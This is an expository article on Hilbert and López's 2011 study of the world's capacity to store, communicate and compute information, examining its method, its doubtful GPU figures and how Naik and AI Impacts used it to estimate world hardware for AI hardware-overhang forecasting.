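# Hilbert and López's estimate of world computing capacity and its use in AI compute forecasting

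## How the 2011 study measured the world's information capacity

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, published in *Science* in February 2011, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated how much information all existing devices, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and supercomputers, could store, communicate and compute in the years 1986 to 2007. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers.

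Hilbert, an economist by training, was then a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California and had run an information-society programme for the United Nations in Latin America. López was a telecommunications engineer and a graduate student at the Open University of Catalonia. They intended the study as social science. Hilbert told Scientific American, in *Down in the Data Dumps* (2011), that researchers in the field had long talked about the information society without treating information as something to measure.

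AI forecasters began using the study's computing estimates a few years later. If a program can do human intellectual work, the world's stock of hardware limits how many copies of it can run at once. AI Impacts (2016), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, therefore compared the world's total computing capacity with estimates of the human brain's computing power to see how many minds as efficient as human ones existing machines could support. Naik (2014) had already compiled notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, on how the world's computation is divided among clusters, desktops and other machines and how fast the supply could grow. Naik took most of the numbers from Hilbert and López. Few other sources were available. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, described the period from 1986 to 2007 as the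 last time anyone had measured the world's hardware.

### Earlier counts

Hilbert and López traced this kind of work back to Japan and to Ithiel de Sola Pool, who in 1983 estimated how many words 17 major media had transmitted in the United States each year from 1960 to 1977. Pool's figures showed print losing ground to electronic media. The 2011 study may have been the first time-series study of this kind for the whole world, but Pool's came earlier for the United States. This qualifies Hilbert's remark in the announcement of the 2011 study, Wu (2011), *How much information is there in the world?*, that it was the first time-series study of humankind's ability to handle information.

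In *How Much Information Is There In the World?* (1997), Lesk used quick multiplication to estimate that the world held a few thousand petabytes of information (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). For example, people took about 52 billion photographs a year, which at 10 kilobytes each would fill 520 petabytes. Lesk estimated the world's disk space by analogy with population. The largest city holds about 1/300 of the world's people, so the largest disk installation, at 75 terabytes, might hold 1/300 of the world's disk space, for a world total of 22,500 terabytes.

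A team at Berkeley then tried to count only new information. *How Much Information?* (Lyman and Varian, 2000) estimated that storing a year's production of print, film, optical and magnetic content would take about 1.5 billion gigabytes, or 250 megabytes per person. The second edition, *How Much Information? 2003* (Lyman and Varian, 2003), repeated the estimate with data for 2002. Market researchers at International Data Corporation (IDC), sponsored by the storage company EMC, used a broader definition. *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Chute and colleagues, 2008) estimated that people and machines created, captured or replicated 281 exabytes of information in 2007 (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). Roger Bohn and James Short's 2009 report on American consumers used surveys of how people spend their time to measure how much information they took in. Computer games and films made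 up 99.2% of that data.

These researchers reached different results because they were measuring different things, and the differences can be large, as with television. Researchers counting unique information include a programme once, however many sets receive it. Those counting consumption multiply the audience by the hours watched, and those counting capacity add up what the sets and networks can carry. The Berkeley team found that stations worldwide made about 69 petabytes of original television in 2002, and that telephone calls accounted for 97% of new information flows. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López's two-part article on their method (2012), compares these results with their own. By their count, the world's television sets displayed 1,113,000 petabytes in 2000, and television supplied well over nine tenths of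 all communication.

Hilbert and López preferred to measure capacity for practical reasons. Nobody has a workable test for whether information is new, for example whether a rock song built from three familiar chords counts. Surveys of media use cover few countries and leave it unclear how to count a radio playing in the background. AI forecasters also need a measure of capacity, because idle computers could be put to use.

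### Devices times performance

The inventory covers 60 technologies, 21 analog and 39 digital, compared with between 25 and 33 tracked by the earlier teams. For each technology, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices in the world by the performance of a single device, then added up the results. Hilbert handled the device counts and other social statistics, and López handled the technology.

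A complication arises because people keep machines for years while new models get faster. The devices in use in 2007 came from several years of sales, and each year's models had a performance of their own. The calculation therefore runs over years of purchase as well as over kinds of device:

capacity in a given year = sum, over every kind of device and every year of purchase, of (devices still in use × performance per device)

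Take a country with one kind of computer. The numbers here are invented.

| Year of purchase | Computers still in use in 2007 | MIPS per computer | Total MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2006 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 2007 | 150 | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| All years | 370 | | 580,000 |

If the statistician had multiplied all 370 computers by the speed of the 2007 model, the answer would have been 740,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), which is 28% too high. The result also depends on how long people keep their machines. If owners had scrapped every computer from 2005, the total would be 480,000 MIPS.

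According to the *Science* paper, Hilbert and López used 1,120 sources for their estimates. About 300 of these concern computation, including the TOP500 list of supercomputers and two private collections of computer speed ratings, by Roy Longbottom and John McCallum. Where a series had a gap, they interpolated linearly or exponentially, depending on the process. The choice matters when growth is fast. For example, if a hypothetical series rose from 100 to 400 over two years, linear interpolation would give 250 for the middle year, while exponential interpolation would give 200. Where sources contradicted each other, Hilbert and López looked for a reasonable middle ground.

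Many countries publish no figures on the devices their people own, so the authors used at least two typical profiles, one for the richer countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and one for everywhere else. Because the second profile covers very different places, a world total built this way is more reliable than any regional share.

López and Hilbert (2012) give the assumptions behind each series in an appendix of about 300 pages, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*. Section E covers computation. They published the appendix so that others could replicate and improve the estimates. They also revised some themselves, raising their estimate of world storage in 2007 from 295 exabytes in the *Science* paper to 309 exabytes a year later.

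### Why a megabyte of 1986 counts for less

Measuring storage and communication capacity required more than device counts and hardware ratings. A one-megabyte disk holds eight million zeros or ones in any year, but how much video fits on it depends on compression, which removes data that a receiver could have predicted.

Hilbert and López took their unit from the information theory of Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined one bit as the amount of information that cuts a receiver's uncertainty in half. A video frame identical to the one before it removes no uncertainty and so carries no information, even though it can take up a lot of disk space. Removing such redundancy brings a file's size closer to the amount of information it contains. Hilbert and López therefore measured all content in "optimally compressed bits", the size it would have if compressed with the best methods of 2007 to a quality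 that a human observer could not tell from the original.

Hilbert and López illustrate their method with one megabyte of disk space used for video in each of the four years they studied. The best compression method of 2007, MPEG-4, shrinks video to a sixtieth of its size. For 1986 they assumed no compression, so the megabyte held 1/60, or 0.017, of an optimally compressed megabyte. By 1993 a common format was Cinepak, which compresses by a factor of 20, so the figure rises to 20/60, or 0.33. For 2000 they assumed MPEG-1, which compresses by a factor of 27, giving 0.45. In 2007 people were using MPEG-4, so the megabyte counts in full, sixty times its 1986 value.

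Applying this adjustment to the world's disks and cables requires knowing what sort of content they carry and which formats people use. Statistics on both are poor, so the storage and communication series have estimates only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. The adjustment is large even in 2007, the last year. Digital devices then had 363 exabytes of hardware capacity, and Hilbert and López estimated that these devices held 276 exabytes of optimally compressed information.

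### A different unit for computing

Hilbert and López wrote in the *Science* paper that computation has no counterpart to Shannon's bit, and that the theoretical, methodological and statistical bases of their computing estimates were less solid than those for storage and communication. They measured computation in MIPS, a choice "imposed upon us by the reality of available statistics".

The second part of Hilbert and López's 2012 article discusses alternatives to MIPS. Their MIPS figures refer to Dhrystone 1.1, a small standard program from the 1980s that tests a processor mainly on whole-number and text operations. These ratings depend on a machine's design and on how fast it moves data in and out, so they overstate the performance of some computers and understate that of others. The industry's SPEC tests were a possible replacement, but their publisher revised them every few years, so scores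 from 1992 and 2006 are not comparable. Supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs, highly parallel chips made for displays) are usually rated in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, which count arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. But MIPS ratings were by far the most common for the 1980s and 1990s, so they are necessary for a series that starts in 1986.

The study had to convert GPU ratings from FLOP/s to MIPS. Any fixed conversion rate assumes a typical chip and workload, so none is right in general. One instruction can trigger several floating-point operations on a parallel chip, while a simple processor without floating-point circuits may need dozens of instructions for a single operation.

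The computing figures do not account for improvements in software. With a better algorithm, a 2007 machine running at 1 MIPS could finish tasks that were out of reach at that speed in 1986. Hilbert and López wanted to correct for this as they had for compression, and noted that doubling an algorithm's speed is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. But the correction would have required data that nobody collects on which algorithms the world's PCs, phones and supercomputers run and how often. Since the storage figures do include gains from compression, the finding that computing grew much faster than storage, if anything, understates the gap.

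Estimating computing capacity required only device counts and performance ratings. It didn't require compression statistics, so Hilbert and López could estimate it for every year of the period.

Hilbert and López sorted computers into two groups by whether the user directs them. The general-purpose group consists of personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers are built into other devices and follow logic that the user cannot change. The study samples three kinds: microcontrollers, which regulate everything from microwave ovens to cars; digital signal processors, which translate between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and cameras; and GPUs.

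A single device can contribute to both groups. A PC's central processor counts as general-purpose and its graphics chip as application-specific, and mobile phones are split in the same way. Hilbert and López deliberately left the application-specific inventory incomplete. They remarked that dice cups and roulette wheels would strictly belong in it, as analog generators of random numbers. But they wanted only to show that this group had more capacity than the general-purpose one, and three large families of chips were enough for that.

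The label "application-specific" is awkward for AI forecasters because it describes how people used graphics chips in the period, as fixed parts of a display system. Hilbert and López observed in 2012 that the parallel structure of GPUs makes them better than ordinary processors at a range of complex algorithms, and AI developers later used them for such work.

### Installed and effective capacity

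All the main computing figures refer to installed capacity, which is what existing machines could do if they all ran at full speed around the clock. Effective capacity is smaller because it counts only the time devices are in use. Hilbert and López report effective capacity for communication but installed capacity for storage, because they had no data on how full the world's disks were.

Hilbert and López's figures for the internet in 2007 vary widely with the definition used. If every subscriber had used the full promised bandwidth all day, the network would have had to carry 13,600 exabytes that year. People reported being online for about 1.6 hours a day, and scaling by 1.6/24 gives 907 exabytes. Data on the main trunk lines indicated only about 68 exabytes, because a connection is mostly idle while its user reads the screen.

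For general-purpose computers, Hilbert and López could make only the first of these two reductions. They multiplied installed capacity by the hours in which people use each kind of machine and called the result "gross" effective capacity. This figure still overstates the computing done, because a processor, like an internet connection, is idle for much of a session. The overstatement is greater for phones, which compute very little during most of their time in use, than for supercomputers, which run close to their limits.

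## What the study found for 1986 to 2007, and how firm the computing figures are

Computing capacity grew much faster than storage or communication capacity between 1986 and 2007. The table below gives the *Science* paper's figures for installed storage and computing capacity and for effective broadcasting and telecommunication capacity. Total growth is calculated from the first and last values in each row.

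| | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 | Total growth per year | Growth per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (exabytes) | 2.6 | 15.8 | 54.5 | 295 | 25% | 23% |
| Broadcasting (exabytes a year) | 432 | 715 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 7% | 6% |
| Telecommunication (exabytes a year) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 65 | 30% | 28% |
| General-purpose computing (MIPS) | 3.0 × 10^8 | 4.4 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^11 | 6.4 × 10^12 | 61% | 58% |
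| Application-specific computing (MIPS) | 4.3 × 10^8 | about 1.8 × 10^10 | about 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 86% | 83% |

The *Science* paper has no totals for application-specific computers in 1993 and 2000. In their 2012 article, Hilbert and López give combined totals for general-purpose and application-specific computers of 2.25 × 10^16 instructions per second in 1993 and 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000. The table's application-specific values for those years are these totals minus the general-purpose part.

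In one passage of the same article, Hilbert and López put the world's communication in 2007 at 1.15 zettabytes instead of 1.9 zettabytes. This looks like a mistake, since elsewhere in the article they give 1,150 exabytes (1.15 zettabytes) as the figure for 2000, and 1.9 zettabytes for broadcasting in 2007.

Digital devices held a quarter of the world's stored information in 2000 and 94% of it in 2007. Telecommunication grew slowly until broadband arrived, then rose 29-fold in seven years. Broadcasting still carried nearly all communicated information in 2007 and was growing at about the pace of the world economy, so storage grew faster than communication. Everything people sent and received would have filled the world's storage in 2.2 days in 1986 and in almost eight weeks in 2007.

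### Total growth and growth per person

The best-known growth rates from the study, 58% for general-purpose and 83% for application-specific computing, are rates per person. Total capacity grew faster because the population grew too. General-purpose capacity rose about 21,300-fold in 21 years, and the constant yearly rate that produces this rise is

(6.4 × 10^12 ÷ 3.0 × 10^8)^(1/21) = 1.607, or 61% a year.

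For application-specific computers the same calculation gives 1.857, or 86% a year.

The storage figures in the *Science* paper provide a check that population growth explains the difference between the total and per-person growth rates. Hilbert and López put storage in 1986 at 2.6 exabytes, or 539 megabytes per person, which implies 4.8 billion people. For 2007 they give 404 billion CD-ROMs' worth, or 61 discs per person, which implies 6.6 billion. The population therefore grew by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the annual growth factors for total capacity, 1.607 and 1.857, by 1.015 gives 1.58 and 1.83, which match the published per-person rates.

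Readers understandably took 58%, the growth rate per person, for the growth rate of total capacity. The abstract of the *Science* paper does not say that the rate is per person, and Wu wrote in the university's announcement that worldwide computing capacity had grown 58% a year. Naik used 58% and 83% as growth rates of total capacity, while Grace used 61% and 86%. The mistake matters little over short periods. Seven years of growth at 58% multiplies capacity by 25, compared with 28 at 61%.

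The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Total general-purpose capacity doubled about every 17.5 months and total application-specific capacity about every 13.4 months. The published doubling times of 18 and 14 months are again per person. Combined capacity grew from 7.3 × 10^8 to 1.96 × 10^14 MIPS, growing 81% a year and doubling every 14 months.

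### Faster machines and more machines

Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by ...*, split this growth into increases in the number of devices and in their average performance. The last row of the table below comes from the combined totals in the 2012 article.

| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
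| General-purpose capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Performance per device | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| Application-specific capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |
| Number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Performance per device | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
| Both groups together | 63% | 87% | 95% | 81% |

Growth in the number of computers and growth in hardware performance multiply, so for general-purpose computers 1.08 × 1.49 gives 1.61. Faster hardware accounts for most of the growth in every period. In the text of the article, Hilbert mistakenly describes 61% and 86% as growth in the number of computers, but the article's table gives 8% and 14%.

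After 2000, growth in general-purpose capacity slowed from 82% to 56% a year, while application-specific capacity began to double every year. Hilbert attributes this doubling mainly to progress in graphics chips. The combined growth rate of 81%, and especially the 95% rate for the last seven years, therefore depends on how well the study measured those chips.

The *Science* paper also gives a year-by-year growth series for general-purpose computers. Growth stays near 40% until the early 1990s, peaks at 88% in 1998 and then falls to about 60%. Hilbert and López calculated each percentage by dividing that year's capacity by the sum of the capacities of all earlier years since 1977. They therefore wrote that each new year allowed people to carry out about 60% of the computations that all earlier general-purpose computers could have performed. Under any steady exponential growth, this ratio equals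 the annual growth rate. If capacity grows by 60% a year, the earlier years add up to 1/1.6 + 1/1.6² + 1/1.6³ and so on, or 1/0.6 of the current year's capacity.

### Which computers held the capacity

In 1986 pocket calculators supplied 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity, more than any other kind of device. By 2000 personal computers supplied 86%. Their share then fell as game consoles and phones became more powerful. For 2007 Hilbert and López give two distributions, one for installed capacity and one for gross effective capacity, which counts only the hours when people use a machine.

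| General-purpose computers, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of gross effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Videogame consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

The two smallest installed shares are swapped in Naik's notes, which list supercomputers at 0.03%. That cannot be right, because gross effective capacity was at least 5.8% of installed capacity. Even if supercomputers ran all the time, an installed share of 0.03% would give them at most about 0.5% of effective capacity. Hilbert and López report 4%, which is consistent with an installed share of 0.3%.

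Supercomputers and servers have larger shares in the second column because they run for more of the day. Hilbert and López estimated that companies use their servers a third of the time. The shift was much larger in 1986, when servers and mainframes held 89% of effective capacity and most of the other installed capacity was in devices that people seldom used, such as calculators.

Over the two decades, gross effective capacity stayed between 5.8% and 9.1% of installed capacity. For 2007, this range gives roughly 4 to 6 × 10^17 instructions per second. Hilbert and López concluded that people had at least 10 to 20 times more computing power than they used. The actual unused capacity was larger, because gross effective capacity overstates the computing done. Wu announced that the world's general-purpose computers "computed" 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, but that number is their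 installed capacity.

The usage estimate covers general-purpose computers only. Hilbert and López made none for graphics chips, which held far more of the installed capacity.

### Graphics chips and the combined total

General-purpose and application-specific computing capacity together came to 1.96 × 10^14 MIPS in 2007, or about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second. GPUs accounted for 1.84 × 10^14 MIPS, which is 97% of the application-specific part and 94% of the combined total. All the PCs, servers, consoles, phones and supercomputers contributed about 3% of the total, and microcontrollers and digital signal processors another 3%.

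Hilbert and López had less confidence in the application-specific group, which they called their "least complete" inventory in the *Science* paper. In 2012 they described the general-purpose inventory as complete. The total of 2 × 10^20 comes almost entirely from one series in the less complete application-specific inventory.

Two comparisons suggest that the GPU figure is too high, at least as a measure of floating-point performance. PCs held 66% of general-purpose capacity, or 4.2 × 10^12 MIPS, and the GPU total is 44 times as large. If all GPUs were in PCs, the average PC would have had a graphics chip 44 times as fast as its main processor. Consoles also contain graphics chips, and including their processors reduces the ratio to 32.

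The other comparison depends on how many PCs there were in 2007. The *Science* paper counts 0.6 billion internet subscriptions that year, but there were more PCs than subscriptions because many PCs were offline or shared a connection. If there were one billion PCs, the GPU total comes to 184,000 MIPS per PC, or 184 billion instructions per second. With only 0.6 billion PCs, it would be about 307 billion.

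*Computing with GPUs and Cells*, an article by Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics industry, gives speeds for two expensive graphics cards. It lists about 200 billion FLOP/s for Nvidia's 7800 GTX 512, one of the fastest cards on sale shortly before 2007, and estimates about 500 billion for the newer GeForce 8800. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, the study's total implies that the average PC worldwide had graphics nearly as fast as the 7800 GTX 512.

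Most PCs had no such card. According to the Wikipedia article *Graphics processing unit*, computers with integrated graphics made up about 90% of PC shipments in early 2007. Integrated graphics share the computer's main memory and tend to be much weaker than a separate card. If the share among PCs in use was also 90% and these machines added almost nothing to the total, each of the remaining 100 million PCs would have needed a card capable of 1,840 billion FLOP/s, more than three times the estimate for the GeForce 8800.

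Even on more generous assumptions, with integrated chips averaging 10 billion FLOP/s and a GeForce 8800 in every PC with a separate card, the average for all PCs would be 59 billion, about a third of what the study implies. With the 7800 GTX 512 instead, it would be 29 billion, about a sixth. Most owners of separate cards had something slower or older than either model. The figure for integrated chips is an assumption, but the result depends mainly on the separate cards.

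The gap has several possible causes. The study may have assumed too much performance for the average chip, for example by relying on manufacturers' peak ratings. Such ratings could be very high. The Jon Peddie article cites an announced 2.18 trillion FLOP/s for the PlayStation 3 console, four times its estimate for the GeForce 8800. Or the conversion to MIPS may have counted each floating-point operation as several instructions, in which case the total could be reasonable in MIPS but misleading if read as FLOP/s. Section E of the appendix by López and Hilbert covers the ratings and conversion rates. The comparisons here start from the published total, so they cannot show which cause explains the gap.

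An error of this size would also lower the growth rate. If the GPU figure for 2007 is five times too high and the figures for 1986 are right, the two groups' combined capacity grew by about 70% a year instead of 81%. The rate for 2000 to 2007 would change less if the figures for 2000 contain the same overstatement, because GPUs already supplied most of the capacity by then.

Hilbert and López wanted only to show that the application-specific group was larger than the general-purpose group and that its lead was growing, so they did not need an accurate GPU total. Microcontrollers and signal processors alone had about 5.7 × 10^12 MIPS in 2007, nearly as much as all general-purpose computers. The application-specific group would therefore still be larger if GPUs had only a hundredth of their published capacity. Including the devices that the study left out would only increase the group's lead.

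AI forecasters need the size of the total, and the general-purpose figure of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second is by far the more reliable of the two totals. It is based on a complete inventory, and MIPS ratings were common for the kinds of machine it covers. But it leaves out graphics chips, the hardware best suited to AI.

### The comparison with a human brain

To give readers a sense of scale, Hilbert and López compared the general-purpose total with the greatest number of nerve impulses that one human brain could carry out per second. They assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and at most 1,000 impulses per second:

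10^11 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^17 impulses per second.

The world's general-purpose computers could carry out 64 times as many instructions as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one person. In the *Science* paper, Hilbert and López described the two numbers as in the same ballpark. They later wrote on their web page that the capacity of all computing devices equalled the maximum number of nerve impulses in 64 people, and that in 1999 it had equalled those of one person. However, the figure of 64 covers only general-purpose computers, and including application-specific ones would raise it to almost 2,000.

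The result depends heavily on the firing rate. The calculation assumes that every neuron fires at once at the maximum rate, a thousand impulses per second. If neurons averaged one impulse per second, the same formula would give 10^14, and the general-purpose computers of 2007 would match 64,000 brains. The calculation also compares the brain's maximum with the computers' installed capacity. At Hilbert and López's estimated usage rates, the computing done in 2007 would correspond to about four to six brains at full activity.

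The calculation also treats one nerve impulse arriving at one connection as equivalent to one processor instruction. Hilbert and López gave no argument for this. A computer might need many instructions, or only a few, to reproduce what one impulse contributes to thought.

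## Estimates of world hardware built on the study, 2014 to 2016

AI forecasters wanted a figure for the world's hardware because the amount available affects how abruptly advanced AI could arrive. If programmers work out how to build a human-level AI long after the hardware for it has become cheap, anyone with the program could run copies on every machine they could access. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is ready. If the software is ready while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI systems stay rare.

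The argument goes back at least to a talk that Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave in October 2010. They were answering writers such as Hans Moravec, who expected Moore's law to make human-level processors cheap by about 2040 and human-level AI to follow within 30 years. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized their reply that an early arrival of such AI would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while programmers struggle with the software, so the later they succeed, the more hardware is available. Salamon (2011) added that people can copy software, and that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when AI arrives may run it much faster than a human thinks.

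The size of an overhang depends on how much hardware exists and how much of it one AI needs. The definition in LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes the second quantity, since a new algorithm might need only a small fraction of the easily available computers. If the first human-level AI needed most of the world's computers, there would be no overhang.

Some people worried about AI concluded that developers should advance it quickly, so that the smartest systems always use a large share of the hardware and no backlog of unused hardware builds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this conclusion in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, because they think researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought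 applies the overhang argument to AI research and argues that soon after AI can do that work, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

In 2014 MIRI had three practical questions about the world's computing hardware, which Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, listed in *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)*. How quickly could a government or corporation expand its computing capacity for a push toward human-level AI? How much computation could a government restrict if it saw AI as a threat? How much extra computing could a government or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) get by running existing machines near full capacity? Muehlhauser hired Vipul Naik as a contractor to research these questions.

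### Naik's estimate for 2014

Naik guessed that the world's computers could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s) at full capacity, and that they actually performed 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS.

Naik shows no calculation for either range, and the trend in Hilbert and López's data supports only the bottom of the first. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, seven more years of growth at 81% from their combined total for 2007 give

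1.96 × 10^20 × 1.81^7 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

At the faster growth rate of 2000 to 2007, 95% a year, capacity would have reached 2.1 × 10^22 in 2014. To reach 10^24 by then, it would have needed to more than triple every year. If the study's figure for graphics chips is five times too high, the trend gives only about 2 × 10^21, well below Naik's range.

Naik's own extrapolation, elsewhere in the same notes, is also lower. It multiplies the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second of general-purpose computers by 15 to 50, which gives 1 to 3 × 10^20. Adding application-specific devices in their 2007 proportion raises the range to between 3 × 10^21 and 10^22.

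The upper end of the range may come from a misreading. Naik took 6.4 × 10^18 to be the number of computations that people's machines carried out each second in 2007, but Hilbert and López give it as installed capacity. Reading it as work done would lead to scaling it up to allow for idle machines. Naik's two ranges differ by a factor of exactly 100, which would fit computers that work 1% of the time, and Naik quotes an estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that home computers use 0.1% to 1% of their capacity. But the trend figure of about 10^22 already includes idle capacity, so multiplying it by 100 to get 10^24, the top of the range, counts the idle time twice.

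Naik warned that running all the world's computers at full capacity would be unsustainable because of the energy required, and a rough calculation supports this. Titan, an American supercomputer built from GPUs and ordinary processors, delivered 1.76 × 10^16 FLOP/s on about 10 megawatts, according to AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018). At that efficiency, 10^22 FLOP/s would take 5,700 gigawatts, or 50 petawatt-hours a year. Naik puts the electricity use of all computing at about 1 petawatt-hour a year in one passage and about 20 in another, and 20 was roughly the whole world's electricity consumption for all purposes. The true requirement would be lower than 50, because gaming chips can do more arithmetic per watt than Titan at lower precision, but anyone who seized the world's computers would still have trouble powering them all at full speed.

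Naik also doubted that existing specialized chips would help much with new tasks. In the notes, Naik names two kinds, ASICs, which are designed for one application, and FPGAs, whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The point holds for a Bitcoin-mining chip or the controller in a washing machine. It is weaker for FPGAs, because they can be reconfigured, and it does not hold for GPUs, which made up nearly all of the study's application-specific group. Naik calls that whole group ASICs. A reader who took the label literally would count only general-purpose computers as available for AI. Extending the trend for those computers gives about 2 × 10^20 in 2014, about a sixtieth of the combined figure.

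New chips could also add to the stock. Naik found that when orders exceed deliveries by as much as 40%, the semiconductor industry catches up within six months. Designers developed specialized chips for mining the cryptocurrency Litecoin within two years of its launch, although people had expected Litecoin to resist such chips. This bears on Muehlhauser's first question because a rich government would not have to rely on existing machines.

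### The reply from AI Impacts

In early 2016 Katja Grace and AI Impacts noticed that hardware on the scale Naik estimated would cost an implausible amount of money, and Grace described the puzzle in a blog post, *Mysteries of global hardware*. Naik's range was two years old, and the trend suggested that capacity had since tripled, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s), that much hardware would be worth $10^14 to $10^16, or 40% to 4,000% of all the wealth in the world.

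AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* makes the same objection in terms of yearly cost, using Naik's original range. If hardware lasts three years, a price of $3 per GFLOPS works out to $1 per GFLOPS per year. Maintaining 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s would then cost $10^13 to $10^15 a year. Gross world product was about $8 × 10^13, so the world would have been spending 13% to 1,300% of its income on computers.

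Grace considered other explanations for the anomaly. Most hardware might have been in huge projects that bought it unusually cheaply, but the price figures already covered supercomputers, and Titan was no cheaper per computation than its component chips. The figure for world wealth might have been wrong, but a comparison with world product gave the same anomaly. The remaining possibility was an error in the hardware estimate.

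AI Impacts therefore made a new estimate from what people spend.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware in 2015 | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity bought that year at $3 per GFLOPS (FLOP/s) | 1 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Three years of such purchases | 3 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| After a downward allowance of up to a factor of four | 7.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| With the 2007 total as a floor | 2 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

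The spending range is wide because the sources differ. One forecast put hardware spending at $418 billion in 2012, and another series from the same statistics company starts at $987 billion for 2013. A third source gave revenue of $193 billion for 2009.

AI Impacts made the downward allowance because much hardware costs more than the cheapest, and because people probably bought less capacity in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015. If purchases grow by 81% a year, three years of purchases add up to 1.9 times the latest year's instead of three times, so faster growth means a smaller stock under this method. It thought that longer-lived hardware and falling prices offset part of this reduction.

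In the last step, AI Impacts raised the lower end of its estimate to Hilbert and López's total for 2007, because it thought the world's hardware was unlikely to have shrunk since then.

The result was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015, at most 15% of Naik's lower bound. It implied that capacity had grown between 0% and 25% a year since 2007, after growing about 81% a year for two decades. Grace called this another puzzle and did not resolve it.

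The 0% follows from using the 2007 total as the floor, so it is not a finding. The growth range also depends on that total being right. If the study's GPU figure is five times too high, the 2007 total falls to about 5 × 10^19, the original spending range no longer needs a floor, and growth would be 5% to 46% a year. The slowdown would then be much smaller, because the trend before 2007 would also fall, to about 70%.

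### Units or a real slowdown

Grace later checked the 2007 total against hardware prices. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) had extended a series on computing power per dollar, and Grace took from it a 2007 price of about $5 per 1,000 MIPS. At that price the whole inventory would have cost $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world product, which Grace concluded was affordable.

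The check is weaker than it looks because it applies the price of ordinary processors to a total made up almost entirely of graphics chips. At $5 per 1,000 MIPS, the 184,000 MIPS of graphics capacity that the study implies for each of a billion PCs would have cost $920, yet most new PCs had no separate graphics card. So either the GPU total is too high or GPUs cost far less per operation than Grace's price.

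Grace's two prices also conflict with each other. A thousand MIPS is a billion instructions per second, so if instructions and floating-point operations are equivalent, as AI Impacts assumed, the price of a billion operations per second fell only from $5 in 2007 to $3 in 2015, or 6% a year. According to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. At that rate, the price would have fallen to 5 cents by 2015.

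The choice of unit explains little of this for ordinary processors. Muehlhauser and Rieber listed one Intel chip, the Core i5-4430, at 607 MIPS per dollar in 2014. AI Impacts inferred that they had used a price of $48, which implies about 29,000 MIPS, and found a benchmark result of 15.7 GFLOPS for the same chip. That is roughly two instructions per floating-point operation. AI Impacts suspected the $48 was a mistake, since the chip had cost $175 new. At $175, it cost $6 per 1,000 MIPS, no cheaper than Grace's figure for 2007. This is a single chip, but it suggests that the price of instructions on ordinary processors really had stalled.

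The conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s also changes over time. AI Impacts reports an analysis by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. At those rates, the ratio between the two would change by a factor of about ten over the 21 years of Hilbert and López's study.

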